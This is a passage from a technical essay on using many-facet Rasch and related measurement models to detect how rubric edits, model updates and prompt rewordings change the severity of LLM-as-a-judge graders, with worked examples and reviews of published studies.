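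Sunkavalli ran this test only on model updates, with the rubric unchanged, so the result does not show that measuring agreement would also detect a rubric edit. An update replaces the model and possibly the software that runs it, so it can alter every part of how the judge grades, while a rubric edit keeps the model and changes some of its instructions. The edit may affect only certain answers or change which qualities the judge rewards, and its effects on agreement may cancel out.

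Eleven of the twelve judges scored below the human average, most of them far below, so almost any change in severity moved them closer to it or further away. By contrast, a team that edits its rubric until agreement reaches a target is likely to end up with a judge near the human average. Another edit can then move the judge to the other side of that average with little change in kappa, as the Llama update did.

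### Detecting a shift and correcting for it

Sunkavalli also tested a direct way to detect a shift. As in trend scoring, the old and new versions of a judge score the same small set of anchor essays, and a paired t-test compares the scores. With 20 essays, the test detected the shift at least 86 per cent of the time for four of the five updates. It gave a false alarm in 4 to 6 per cent of comparisons where nothing had changed.

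The fifth update, from Opus 4.5 to 4.6, shifted scores by 19 points and took about 100 essays to detect. Differences between versions on single essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, so an average over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11 to 23 points. The 19-point shift is less than two standard errors even using the smallest of these, while the 133-point Sonnet shift is more than five even using the largest.

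Monitoring kappa on the same anchor essays also works, but less efficiently. It detected the 133-point shift 77 per cent of the time with 20 essays and 93 per cent with 50. The severity test also gives the direction and size of the shift, which a team needs to correct it.

The simplest correction is to measure a judge's average gap from the human scores on some anchor essays and add that amount to all its scores. This reduced the root mean square error against the human scores from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays and to 160 with 100. Stretching or compressing the judge's scale as well reduced it to 154. Matching the full distribution of human scores did worse, at 178, because 100 essays are too few to estimate it. Most of the error remained in every case, since these corrections cannot remove disagreements about individual essays.

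At a pass mark of 600, 56 per cent of all essays passed on their human scores but failed on Nova Lite's. A correction based on 100 anchor essays reduced this share to 10 per cent, but raised the share that Nova Lite wrongly passed from 1 to 16 per cent. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges is fit to make pass/fail decisions unassisted, even after correction.

The correction works much better for comparing averages over time. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the same essays would have scored 133 points lower. Correcting each version separately with 100 anchor essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points for 95 per cent of samples of anchor essays. The same procedure should work for a new rubric version if people have scored the anchor essays by the new rubric's intended standard.

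Sunkavalli found no clear evidence that correcting for severity changes which judges agree best with people, although such a change was expected. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places in the ranking by weighted kappa, but the largest reversal was 0.029, and chance alone could produce reversals of up to about 0.107.

### Scores that are too regular for the model

The judges' scores did not fit the Rasch model well. Their infit values ranged from 0.11 to 0.78, all below the ideal value of 1. An infit of 0.11 means the judge's scores typically differed from the expected scores by only about a third as much as the model predicts (√0.11 ≈ 0.33).

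A likely cause is that one general impression of the essay influences all five competency scores, which testing researchers call a halo effect. The scores are then not independent, so the program's standard errors are too small. In a further experiment with six of the cheaper judges, Sunkavalli asked for each competency score in a separate call, and the correlation between the unexplained parts of the scores fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

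It is not clear that LLM judges show a stronger halo effect than people. The preregistered comparison suggested that they might, but it compared the judges' scores for Portuguese essays with human scores for English essays. When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same English essays as the two human raters, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human.

Because of the misfit, Sunkavalli treats the Rasch model as a description of the data and gets confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the essays rather than relying on the model's standard errors. Sunkavalli also checked every conclusion about severity against plain averages, which put the judges in the same order. This check was possible because every judge had scored every essay.

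Sampling settings can make the problem worse. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on LLM ratings of language learners' writing, Kishore (2026) warns that raters with almost no randomness are hard to analyse with models that expect raters to vary. Setting the temperature to zero to get repeatable verdicts therefore makes the Rasch model's assumptions less realistic.

### Other studies with a fixed rubric

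In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025), ten language models and two certified human raters scored four pieces of Chinese writing by each of 30 American college students. On overall scores, severities ranged from −0.81 logits for one human rater to 1.25 for Gemini 2.0, with standard errors of 0.11. The most lenient language model was ChatGPT 3.5, at −0.37. The language models' scores fit the Rasch model better than in Sunkavalli's data, with infit between 0.70 and 1.41.

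Jiao and colleagues analysed the overall scores and the scores for three traits separately, though they did not vary the rubric. DeepSeek V3 was the most lenient of the ten models on task completion (−0.30) and the second harshest on language use (0.54). These figures are relative to the panel's average on each trait, but the change in rank is large. A rubric edit that gave more weight to language use would probably make DeepSeek V3's overall scores harsher relative to other judges', even if its standard for each trait stayed the same.

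With only 30 students, the study is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to the models. The journal version, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), cautions against using the results to rank models.

*Judging the Judges*, an April 2026 conference paper, found a similar pattern in the scoring of school writing. A language model was about as severe overall as a human expert and agreed well with the expert. But it was more lenient about the development of ideas and harsher about language conventions, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. The paper reports no test of a changed rubric.

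*Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) reports the largest difference in severity. In the study, 187 science teachers watched three classroom videos. For the first task, they wrote about the students' ideas, and for the second, they wrote about how the teacher in the video responded to them. Three human raters, GPT-4 and an older machine-learning system marked whether each response showed the relevant knowledge. GPT-4 was the most lenient rater on both tasks. It was about 1.2 logits more lenient than the human raters on the first task and about 6 logits more lenient on the second. With a difference of 6 logits, a response that has a 50 per cent chance of passing with a human rater has a 99.8 per cent chance with GPT-4.

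Yang and colleagues suggest that the second task leaves more room for interpretation. However, GPT-4 also had a different prompt for each task, with its own rubric and three worked examples, so the rise in leniency may come from the task, the rubric, the examples or some combination. Separating these effects would require at least two versions of the prompt for the same task, and the study used only one per task.

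*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) examines the variation in ratings that remains after a Rasch model has accounted for severity. It uses 1,600 news summaries that eight people had rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Seventeen small open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, rated the same summaries using one fixed prompt. Cong and colleagues fitted one Rasch model to the human ratings and another to the LLM ratings. For each summary and criterion, they then measured the average distance between the ratings and their expected values, which they call "residual hardness".

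Human raters and the models agreed moderately about which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37) but hardly at all about which ratings were hard (0.15). With only the expert human raters and the larger models included, rank agreement on quality rose to 0.69, but agreement on hardness was only 0.09. The models had the most trouble with factual consistency. By a common cut-off within each group, 75 per cent of the consistency ratings were hard for the models and 51 per cent were hard for people. For coherence, the figures were 35 and 57 per cent.

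Residual hardness partly measures disagreement among the raters in a group, so a low value does not mean the ratings are right. The value would also be low if seventeen models all made the same mistake. Still, the result shows that a severity estimate leaves out differences that depend on the criterion, and editing the definition of consistency could cause such differences.

### Has anyone treated the rubric version as a facet?

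A Rasch model that includes rubric versions could take this form:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − β − γ − τ_k

Here β is the severity that a rubric version adds for every judge, and γ is the further change for a particular judge under that version. No published study appears to have fitted such a model to LLM judges using successive versions of one rubric. Three studies come close in different ways.

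Barney, Wind and Krishna (2026), in *Using large language models to evaluate ethical persuasion text*, included the scoring prompt as a facet. Three older models (GPT-3.5, WizardLM and Guanaco) rated several hundred texts, most of them written by GPT-4, for how ethically they try to persuade. In the final analysis, the locations of the 288 scoring prompts ranged from −1.25 to 1.48 logits, and those of the three models from −0.64 to 0.53. The prompts had a wider range, but there were far more of them, and the standard deviations were similar, at 0.48 logits for prompts and 0.59 for models.

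These prompts are different test questions, not versions of one rubric. In one, the LLM rates a text by how often it uses words like "we" and "our", in another by its consistency with its cultural context, and in another by its wisdom. The difference between two such prompts is therefore closer to criterion difficulty, δ, than to β. The Rasch model also has no interaction between prompts and raters, so it assumes that changing the prompt has the same effect on all three raters.

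Barney and colleagues removed prompts that fitted the model poorly, and four more whose difficulty depended on the sex associated with the text. This is reasonable when building a test, because the remaining prompts work together. But a team checking an edit would need to keep prompts that affect some texts more than others, because those are the effects it is looking for.

Kishore treats prompt wording, model and repeated run as separate sources of variation, but uses generalizability theory instead of a Rasch model to estimate how much each contributes to the variance in scores. Differences in severity between prompts correspond to β, and the interaction between prompts and models corresponds to γ. The interaction between prompts and responses measures how much a change of wording reorders the responses. Such reordering is one sign of a selective shift, which the equation above has no term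 for.

The tutorial's 7,200 ratings are simulated, so its percentages illustrate the method and are not evidence about real judges. Four wordings were too few to estimate the variance in severity between prompts precisely: the estimate was 0.053, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Even a precise estimate would describe how much wordings typically differ, not the effect of a particular edit. Kishore limits the method to wordings that express the same rubric, and regards a paraphrase that adds a criterion as "a different instrument, not a different prompt".

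Sachdeva and Boudol's study of hate speech comes closest to a real test of two versions. Nine current models answered ten questions about each of 70 social media comments, once in the usual order and once in reverse. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the hatefulness of the comments and the difficulty of the questions at values estimated from human ratings, then estimated each model's severity separately for the two orders. The difference between a model's two severities corresponds to β + γ for that model. Because the comments and questions have fixed values, a shift shared by all nine models would also be visible.

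Reversing the order of the questions raised the severity of most models, making them less likely to call a comment hateful. The change was statistically significant for four of the nine: Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are also the four lowest scorers on a general capability index. The significant changes ranged from 0.27 logits for MiniMax to 0.61 for GPT-OSS. If GPT-OSS had been equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", reversing the questions would lower the chance of it choosing the one that indicates more hate from 50 to 35 per cent.

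A single shift for each model may hide differences between questions. Reversing the order moves the question about genocide to the front and the one about sentiment to the end, but it hardly moves the questions in the middle. Sachdeva and Boudol found that severity varies by question under the usual order. In 30 of 90 combinations of model and question, it differed significantly from the model's overall severity. They did not test whether the effect of reversing the order also varies by question.

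The reversal left the wording of the questions unchanged, so it can serve as a control when testing rewordings. It shows that the Rasch model can detect a prompt change as a change in severity, and that a change unrelated to the criteria can shift severity by 0.61 logits.

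## If severity changes with every prompt, what should count as the rater?

A human examiner has their own severity, but a language model has none until someone gives it a prompt. A different prompt may change that severity, as Sachdeva and Boudol's reversed questions did.

Analysts can treat the LLM as the rater and the prompt as noise, treat each LLM-prompt pair as a separate rater, or keep the LLM and the rubric version as separate facets that may interact. This choice determines whether the results show the effect of a rubric edit.

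### The model as the rater

Most Rasch studies of LLM judges treat the model as the rater. Cong and colleagues, for example, estimate one severity for each of their 17 models. Sunkavalli does the same for twelve judges but warns that the estimates hold only for one rubric prompt, one hosting platform and one set of sampling settings.

This works while the prompt stays the same, because every judge gets the same instructions. But the equation has no term for an edit to the prompt. If the judges grade one set of answers with the old version and another set with the new one, a harsher rubric will lower the estimated quality of the answers graded with it. If they grade every answer with both versions, each judge's single α will fall between its two severities, and the difference between versions will show up only as misfit.

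Generalizability theory, which Kishore uses, treats the prompt as noise more explicitly, because it models the prompts in a study as a sample of all those a researcher would accept. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) does this with three common types of prompt: a basic prompt, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and one that imitates retrieval of reference material. The choice of prompt, including its interaction with the model, accounted for little of the variance compared with other sources.

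But a shift in severity can be large even when it accounts for a small share of the variance. In Kishore's simulated ratings, differences in severity between four prompts make up only 3.3 per cent of the variance, yet the average score ranges from 2.47 under one prompt to 3.04 under another, on a scale from 0 to 5. Most of the variance in such data comes from differences in the quality of the answers. A shift of half a point is small by comparison, but it would matter a great deal to anyone near a pass mark.

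Treating the prompt as noise is also poorly suited to measuring the effect of a particular edit. Generalizability theory distinguishes random facets, whose levels are a sample from a larger set, from fixed facets, whose levels are the only ones of interest. A team that has revised its rubric wants to compare two particular versions, so the rubric version is a fixed facet.

### A term for the rubric version

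If each pairing of a model with a prompt counts as a rater, twelve judges and two rubric versions make 24 raters. The analyst doesn't have to assume that any severity carries over from one version to the other. The effect of the edit on a judge is the difference between that judge's two severities. Sachdeva and Boudol in effect measured the reversal this way, and the method is enough for a team with a single judge.

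With several judges, it helps to separate the part of the change that they share from the part that is specific to each. The equation with a rubric-version facet does this, much as a time facet does for human drift. With j for the judge and v for the version, it is:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α_j − β_v − γ_jv − τ_k

The terms are easiest to interpret if we set β and γ to zero for the old version.

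| Term | Meaning after an edit |
|---|---|
| θ | The quality of the answer, which the model assumes is the same under both versions |
| δ | The difficulty of the criterion, also assumed to be the same |
| α_j | Judge j's severity under the old version |
| β_new | The average change in severity across the judges |
| γ_j,new | How far judge j's change differs from the average change |
| τ_k | The threshold between scores k−1 and k, assumed to be the same |

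Suppose an edit moves Judge A from −0.2 to 0.4 logits, Judge B from 0 to 0.4, and Judge C from 0.2 to 0.1. The changes are +0.6, +0.4 and −0.1, so β_new is their average, 0.3, and the three values of γ are the differences from that average, +0.3, +0.1 and −0.4. Combined with the judges' original severities, these numbers carry the same information as six separate severities and predict exactly the same scores. The equation therefore fits the data no better than treating each pairing as a rater, but it shows how much of the effect the judges share.

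If the γ terms are small compared with β, the new wording makes most judges harsher, and a team could expect a similar shift from an untested judge. If they are large, as they would have been when Sunkavalli replaced an analytic rubric with a holistic one, the average is of little use for predicting how any particular judge will shift.

The value of β also depends on which judges are on the panel. Without Judge C, the average change in the example would be 0.5 instead of 0.3 for the same edit. A published β therefore describes the effect of a rubric edit on a particular set of judges. With only one judge, the team can measure only the sum of β and γ.

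The table's assumptions about δ and τ_k may also fail. An edit to one criterion will probably change that criterion's difficulty more than the others', and a new description of the top score may move only the highest threshold. An analyst can let these terms differ between versions too. Otherwise, β averages over changes that may be quite unequal.

### When can the scores reveal the effect of an edit?

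If a judge scores the same answer under both versions, we can subtract one equation from the other. The answer's quality, the criterion's difficulty, the judge's old severity and the threshold appear in both, so they cancel:

log-odds under old version − log-odds under new version = β_new + γ_j,new

Averaging this over the judges gives β_new, because the γ terms average to zero. The effect is therefore identified, meaning that only one value of β_new fits the scores best.

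With pass/fail verdicts from one judge, we can estimate the shift by counting the answers that went from pass to fail and those that went from fail to pass. Under the model, the ratio of the first count to the second is about e raised to the power of the shift, whatever the quality of the answers, if the random errors in the two verdicts are independent. If 30 answers went from pass to fail and 11 went the other way, the estimated shift is log(30/11), or 1.0 logit.

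Answers that get the same verdict both times do not enter this calculation. Very good and very bad answers therefore contribute almost nothing, even if every version grades them. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, a note on Rasch methods, describes the same problem with perfect scores on ordinary tests. An anchor set of only excellent answers would formally link two rubric versions but show very little about which is harsher.

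A judge with almost no randomness causes another difficulty. If a uniform shift makes such a judge harsher, some answers will go from pass to fail but hardly any from fail to pass, so the ratio of the two counts becomes very large even when the pass mark has moved only slightly. In the security example, eight reports went from pass to fail and none from fail to pass, so the estimated shift is infinite, and we can tell that the judge became harsher but not by how many logits.

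#### Different answers under each version

Now suppose the old version graded last month's answers, the new version graded this month's, and no answer was graded by both. The pass rate fell from 73 to 55 per cent, or from 1.0 to 0.2 in log-odds. For simplicity, assume that all answers within a month are equally good and that last month's had a quality of 1.0. The table lists four explanations for this month's result.

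| Explanation | Quality of this month's answers | β_new | Log-odds of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rubric is harsher | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The answers are worse | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| The answers are better, but the rubric is much harsher | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| The rubric is more lenient, but the answers are much worse | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |

All four fit the data equally well. We can add any constant c to the quality of every new answer and to β_new without changing any probability, because (θ + c) − (β_new + c) = θ − β_new. Grading more answers in the same way would not help. Having the same judge apply the same criteria in both months does not help either, because the constant does not affect the judge or criterion terms.

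Facets, a widely used program for many-facet Rasch analysis, checks for this problem, which Winsteps' manual page *Subset detection = Yes* describes as "an infinity of different sets of estimates" with the same fit. An analyst who turns the check off may miss the problem because, according to Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, the missing link does not affect standard errors or fit statistics. The output therefore looks normal even though its value for β_new is arbitrary. Comparisons between answers graded under the same version remain valid.

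Analysts sometimes replace the missing link with an assumption. In an example from Winsteps' *Subsets*, different candidates responded to different essay prompts. The analyst fixes each group's average ability at zero, so the program attributes every difference between the groups to the difficulty of the prompts. Doing the same with rubric versions would mean assuming that last month's answers and this month's were equally good on average. If the security agent had improved in the meantime, the improvement would appear as a more lenient rubric.

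Randomly assigning answers to the two versions makes the assumption much safer. In a discussion on the *Old Rasch Forum* (2014) about comparing two mark schemes, one suggestion was to treat the groups of pupils as "randomly equivalent". But random assignment reduces precision. If the quality of answers has a standard deviation of 1.5 logits and each version gets 100 answers, chance differences between the two sets alone give the comparison a standard error of 0.21 logits (1.5 × √(2/100)). Grading the same 100 answers under both versions removes that error.

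Examination boards often cannot afford to have every rater grade every examinee. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend having all the raters score one common set of examinees when most examinees can have only one rating. With LLM judges, a complete crossed design is usually affordable. Sunkavalli's audit used 110,571 language model calls and cost about $460, or less than half a cent per call. A team that revises its rubric can usually rescore the old answers with the new version.

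#### When the model changes too

If the provider updates the model at the same time as the team edits the rubric, the team can't separate the two effects, even with a shared set of answers. It would have scores only from the old model with the old rubric and from the new model with the new rubric. Adding a constant to the new model's severity and subtracting it from β_new would leave every probability the same. The team needs scores from at least one of the missing combinations, such as the new model with the old rubric. That combination would show the rubric's effect only on the new model, which may differ from its effect on the old one.

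A team may not know that its model has changed. To check for this, Sunkavalli set the sampling temperature to zero and had every judge score the same twelve essays at the start of data collection, partway through and at the end. A shift in those scores would have stopped the study. A team could run a similar check just before and just after a rubric edit, using the old rubric both times.

### Does severity have a stable value to compare?

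Two rubric versions always differ in ways nobody intended. A new criterion may come with a different order of instructions, a longer prompt, or the word "must" where the old text had "should". If changes like these can move a judge's severity by half a logit, a half-logit difference measured between versions may have nothing to do with the criterion. One could conclude that severity has no stable value and that comparing versions is pointless.

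This objection isn't decisive, because we can treat a rubric version's severity as a distribution over control rewordings of the same rubric instead of one exact value. The average of that distribution is the version's severity, and the spread shows how much wording alone matters. An edit has a detectable effect if it moves the average by clearly more than we would expect by chance, given that spread.

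Suppose severity varies across wordings of the same version with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. If the team tests n wordings of each version and collects enough answers to make other errors negligible, the standard error of the difference in severity between versions is 0.3 × √(2/n). The table shows the results for an edit whose true effect is 0.5 logits.

| Wordings of each version | Standard error of the difference | Effect divided by standard error |
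|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 3.7 |

A 0.5-logit effect can be distinguished from noise with five wordings of each rubric version, but not with one. More answers or repeated runs would not help with one wording, because they only make the severity estimate for that particular text more precise.

The spread of 0.3 is invented but plausible. Two random wordings would typically differ by about 0.42 logits, which is within the range of the significant shifts Sachdeva and Boudol found.

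#### How many rewordings?

A team also has to estimate the spread, which is impossible with one wording of each version. With five of each, it can do so from the differences within the two sets. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate, the 95 per cent interval for a measured effect of 0.5 logits would run from about 0.06 to 0.94. The team could be fairly confident that the new version is harsher, but not about how much harsher.

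Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulates a study of this kind, in which a judge grades 210 answers using three phrasings of its instructions. In one scenario, the judge always gives an answer the same score when the phrasing is the same, so repeating the grading with one phrasing would suggest perfect reliability, however much scores differ between phrasings. Using three phrasings reveals those differences. Over 200 simulated studies, the estimated variance due to phrasing averaged 0.177, close to the true value of 0.175. But the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183, so any one study could be far off.

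Even if a team correctly estimated a true spread of 0.3 logits from three wordings, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.16 to 1.9 logits. With ten wordings, it would run from about 0.21 to 0.55 logits. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings.

Kishore advises settling the rubric first and then varying prompt details that should not matter, such as the order of the score descriptions, the judge's assigned role, and the output format. The spread looks too small if the paraphrases are nearly identical and too large if they alter a criterion.

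Two experts should confirm that the wordings are equivalent before anyone collects scores. Someone who has already seen the scores may be tempted to conclude that a rewording with unusual scores changed the meaning. A team that discards such rewordings will underestimate how much wording affects scores and attribute too many shifts to changes in its criteria.

#### Pairing the rewordings

When an edit adds a single clause, a paired design is more efficient. The team can write five wordings of the old rubric, add the same clause to each, and compare each wording with and without it. The two versions in a pair share most of their text, so most of that text's effect on severity should cancel. If the severities with and without the clause have a correlation of 0.8 across wordings, the standard error of the difference for five pairs drops from 0.19 to 0.08 logits. The clause still has only one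 wording, so the team should vary that too if it wants to draw conclusions about the criterion rather than that particular wording.

#### When wording noise does not matter

A team may only want to compare the exact text it now uses with the text it replaced. It doesn't need control rewordings for that, because no other wordings are in use. As Zhu notes, anyone who deploys a judge commits to one wording and its effects. If the judge fails more answers with the new text than with the old, the team's pass rate will drop, whatever the reason.

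To explain the drop, the team needs to test rewordings. If the shift is well outside the range that rewording alone produces, the new criterion is probably responsible, and the team has to decide whether it wants the stricter standard. If the shift is within that range, the team may be able to keep the criterion and remove the extra severity by phrasing it differently.

### Is a revised rubric a new instrument?

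Choi and colleagues have done the most detailed work on how prompt variants affect LLM judges as measuring instruments. They gave seven judges four versions of each grading prompt: the original, one with typos in prominent words ("task" became "tsak"), one with three extra line breaks, and one with five verbs or adjectives replaced by synonyms ("evaluate" became "assess"). The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, two GPT-4o models, two Qwen3 models and two Llama 4 models. They graded news summaries, dialogue, answers to user queries, and AI-generated images.

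For each judge and criterion, Choi and colleagues fitted a graded response model, a relative of the Rasch model:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_p(θ − b_pk)))

Here θ is the quality of the answer, which all four variants share. Each variant p has its own thresholds, b_pk, and its own discrimination, a_p, which describes how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. A threshold is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of getting score k or higher. (Choi and colleagues write α and β for a and b, but those letters have other meanings here.)

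The Rasch model gives every variant the same discrimination. Suppose there is one threshold, at 0, and a new wording raises the discrimination from 1 to 2. The chance of a pass rises from 0.73 to 0.88 for an answer of quality 1, and falls from 0.27 to 0.12 for an answer of quality −1. The wording has made the judge more lenient on good answers and harsher on bad ones, so no single value of β describes the change.

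Choi and colleagues therefore prefer the more flexible model. Sachdeva and Boudol defend the Rasch tradition, in which poor fit is information about the raters or the thing being measured and not a reason to change the model. Both models are useful for comparing rubric versions, since the Rasch model gives one number for the shift and the more flexible model can show whether that number describes the shift adequately.

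#### Consistency across the variants

To measure consistency, Choi and colleagues group the answers by their score under each variant and calculate how much estimated quality varies within each group. They then divide the standard deviation of this figure across the four variants by its mean, and regard a result below 0.1 as acceptable.

No judge was acceptable on every criterion. When GPT-4o-mini judged summaries, its result was 0.04 for relevance and 0.92 for factual consistency, so the same small edits affected its factual consistency ratings far more. McDonald's ω, a conventional reliability coefficient, was 0.96 for both criteria. Image grading was the least stable task, with results from 0.16 to 1.32.

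More detailed instructions made judges more consistent on many of the dialogue criteria. Adding step-by-step reasoning made several judges more consistent still, but made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five criteria. The amount of wording noise thus depends partly on the rubric, and editing the rubric may change both the noise and the severity. A team cannot assume that the spread it measured for the old rubric applies to the new one.

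The prompts may have added to the instability. The summary prompt, as printed in the paper's appendix, sets a rating scale of 1 to 3 in its instructions but 1 to 5 in its output format. Judges given contradictory instructions might be unusually sensitive to small changes.

This measure of consistency does not detect changes in severity. Suppose the variant with synonyms lowered every score by one point, so that 5s became 4s and 4s became 3s. Each group would contain the same answers under a different label, so the variation within groups would stay the same and the judge would appear perfectly consistent. The thresholds b_pk would reveal the shift, but Choi and colleagues do not report how these differ between variants.

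Choi and colleagues' second measure, marginal reliability, is the share of the variance in estimated quality that is not due to uncertainty in the estimates. They take a value below 0.7 as a sign that a judge "lacks fundamental capability". Zhu objects that reliability also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations of a similar coefficient, a judge that gets 4.72 per cent of its verdicts wrong has a reliability of 0.01 when the answers are about equally good and 0.68 when their quality varies widely.

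Choi and colleagues' results are compatible with this objection. All seven judges had low reliability, between 0.34 and 0.53, when rating whether a reply in a dialogue was understandable. Most replies probably meet this yes/no criterion, so there may have been little variation for any judge to detect.

#### What follows for comparing versions

Choi and colleagues restrict their method to small surface changes to a prompt, because they consider a restructured prompt a new instrument that needs its own tests. By that standard, most rubric edits create a new instrument.

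A team that rewrites its rubric should repeat its validation checks, because evidence that the old version gave consistent scores does not show that the new one will.

But two different instruments can still be compared if they measure the same things, just as two thermometers can be compared in the same water. Choi and colleagues' model works this way, since each prompt variant has its own parameters and the variants share only the quality of the answers. The equation isn't limited to typing errors and synonyms, so an analyst could add the revised rubric as a fifth variant and compare its thresholds with those of the original. The differences among the four existing variants would give a rough noise floor, although such small edits probably understate the effect of ordinary rewording.

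Testing each version separately, as Choi and colleagues recommend, would not provide this comparison, because both versions could be consistent and reliable even if one were a full logit harsher. If the versions also graded different answers, even the thresholds could be misleading. To set the scale, the model fixes the answers' average quality at 0 and standard deviation at 1. Fitting it separately to last month's answers and this month's would in effect treat the two sets as equally good, so any decline in the answers would look like a harsher rubric.

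The comparison depends on both versions measuring quality on the same scale. A revision that only makes the judge require clearer explanations may leave that scale intact, but one that makes it reward repair advice may lead it to rank the same reports differently. The two versions would then be measuring different things.

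## What if an edit changes what is measured, and not only how strictly?

A single severity term for the rubric version cannot represent an edit that changes the order of the answers. The term subtracts the same amount from every answer, so an answer that is one logit above another under the old version must still be one logit above it under the new one.

Suppose Report A is clear but has no repair advice, and Report B is less clear but has some. Under the old version of the rubric, A has a quality of 1.0 logits and B has 0.4. A new clause requiring repair advice lowers A by 0.8 logits and leaves B unchanged, so B now leads, 0.4 to 0.2. A model with one severity term would spread the loss over both reports. It would estimate that the new version is about 0.4 logits harsher and predict 0.6 for A and 0.0 for B, with A still ahead. That estimate would look like any other severity estimate, but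 it is wrong for both reports.

### An average effect of zero

Suppose an edit adds 0.8 logits of severity on medical answers and removes 0.8 on coding answers. One judge grades 200 answers of each kind with both versions of the rubric. For simplicity, each answer has an even chance of passing under the old version, and the random errors in its two verdicts are independent.

| | Medical | Coding | Together |
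|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, old version | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |
| Passes, new version | 62 of 200 | 138 of 200 | 200 of 400 |
| Changed from pass to fail | 69 | 31 | 100 |
| Changed from fail to pass | 31 | 69 | 100 |
| Estimated shift in severity (logits) | +0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |

The last row is the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts above it. For the whole set, the shift is zero and the pass rate is unchanged. The number of changed verdicts is also unremarkable, because grading these borderline answers twice with the old version would change about 100 verdicts in each direction too.

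To represent the edit, the model needs a term for each combination of version v and domain d, called a version-by-domain interaction:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − β_v − φ_vd − τ_k

With only one judge, β_v includes the judge's response to the edit. If we set β and φ to zero for the old version and make the new version's φ terms average zero, the new version's estimates are β = 0 and φ = +0.8 for medicine and −0.8 for coding. The 1.6-logit difference between the domains has a standard error of about 0.31, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

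Without the interaction, β depends on which answers the team includes in the anchor set. If 80 per cent of them were coding answers, the new version would look about half a logit more lenient, but a customer who sends only medical questions would find it 0.8 logits harsher.

### Differential functioning

Testing researchers call the equivalent problem in examinations differential item functioning (DIF). A test question shows DIF if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. A lower pass rate for one group is not enough to show DIF, since that group may have lower ability. In the example, the new rubric version corresponds to the question, and the medical and coding answers correspond to the groups.

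DIF is "uniform" if the question favours one group by the same amount at every level of ability, and "non-uniform" if the advantage grows, shrinks or reverses as ability rises. The word "uniform" can be confusing, because uniform DIF is still a selective shift in the sense used here. All the medical answers lose 0.8 logits, but the coding answers do not.

Raters can also treat groups differently, which Eckes, in *Rater effects*, calls differential rater functioning.

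Sachdeva and Boudol tested their nine models for this on 5,990 comments aimed at 14 identity groups. They again fixed the comments' hatefulness at the human-derived values, and estimated an interaction term for each pairing of model and group. Of the 126 terms, 82 were significant, whereas chance would produce about 13 even at the 10 per cent level. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than each model's overall severity predicted, and they generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted.

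The result for Muslims also shows how much such a test depends on what the analyst holds fixed. All nine models may share a tendency, or the human raters may have scored those comments too low. The test cannot distinguish these explanations, because it treats the human scores as correct for every group.

### What has to stay the same?

Bechger and Maris argue that test responses determine only how much harder one question is than another, not how hard any single question is. They therefore define DIF for pairs of questions.

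If the two versions grade different answers, the shift in each domain is ambiguous, just as a version's overall severity is. Suppose that after an edit the medical pass rate falls from 50 to 31 per cent and the coding pass rate rises from 50 to 69 per cent. At least three explanations fit these changes equally well.

| New answers compared with the old ones | Shift in severity, medical | Shift in severity, coding |
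|---|---|---|
| Equally good | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Better by 0.8 logits | +1.6 | 0 |
| Worse by 0.8 logits | 0 | −1.6 |

The edit may have affected medicine, coding or both. The difference between the two domains is 1.6 logits in every row, but even this holds only if quality changed by the same amount in both.

Shared answers remove the ambiguity only if they come from every domain, because coding answers cannot show how the edit changed the scoring of medical answers. The comparison also cannot show which rubric version was right, so the team needs human labels to find out whether the old one was 0.8 logits too lenient on medical answers.

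If a team has no shared answers, it may be able to use the criteria it did not edit as a reference. If one of ten criteria is reworded and becomes harder relative to the other nine, the new wording is probably the cause. *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* (2022) describes a method that does this without requiring the analyst to name the unchanged items (here, criteria) in advance, though it can fail once half the items have changed. No method of this kind can detect the effect of an instruction such as "be rigorous" if it makes all ten criteria harder by the same amount, because their relative difficulties do not change.

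The software's output can also understate the shift. According to Winsteps' *DIF*, the program first estimates all the measures together, then holds most of them fixed while it estimates the effect for each group. In the medical example, a joint analysis of both versions would put the answers' quality at about −0.4, halfway between the two sets of verdicts. The old version would then appear 0.4 logits too lenient on medical answers and the new one 0.4 too harsh. The team has to subtract one figure from the other to get the full shift of 0.8 logits.

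### When the judge compares two answers

When a judge chooses between two answers, any severity β that the rubric version adds to both cancels:

(θ_A − β) − (θ_B − β) = θ_A − θ_B

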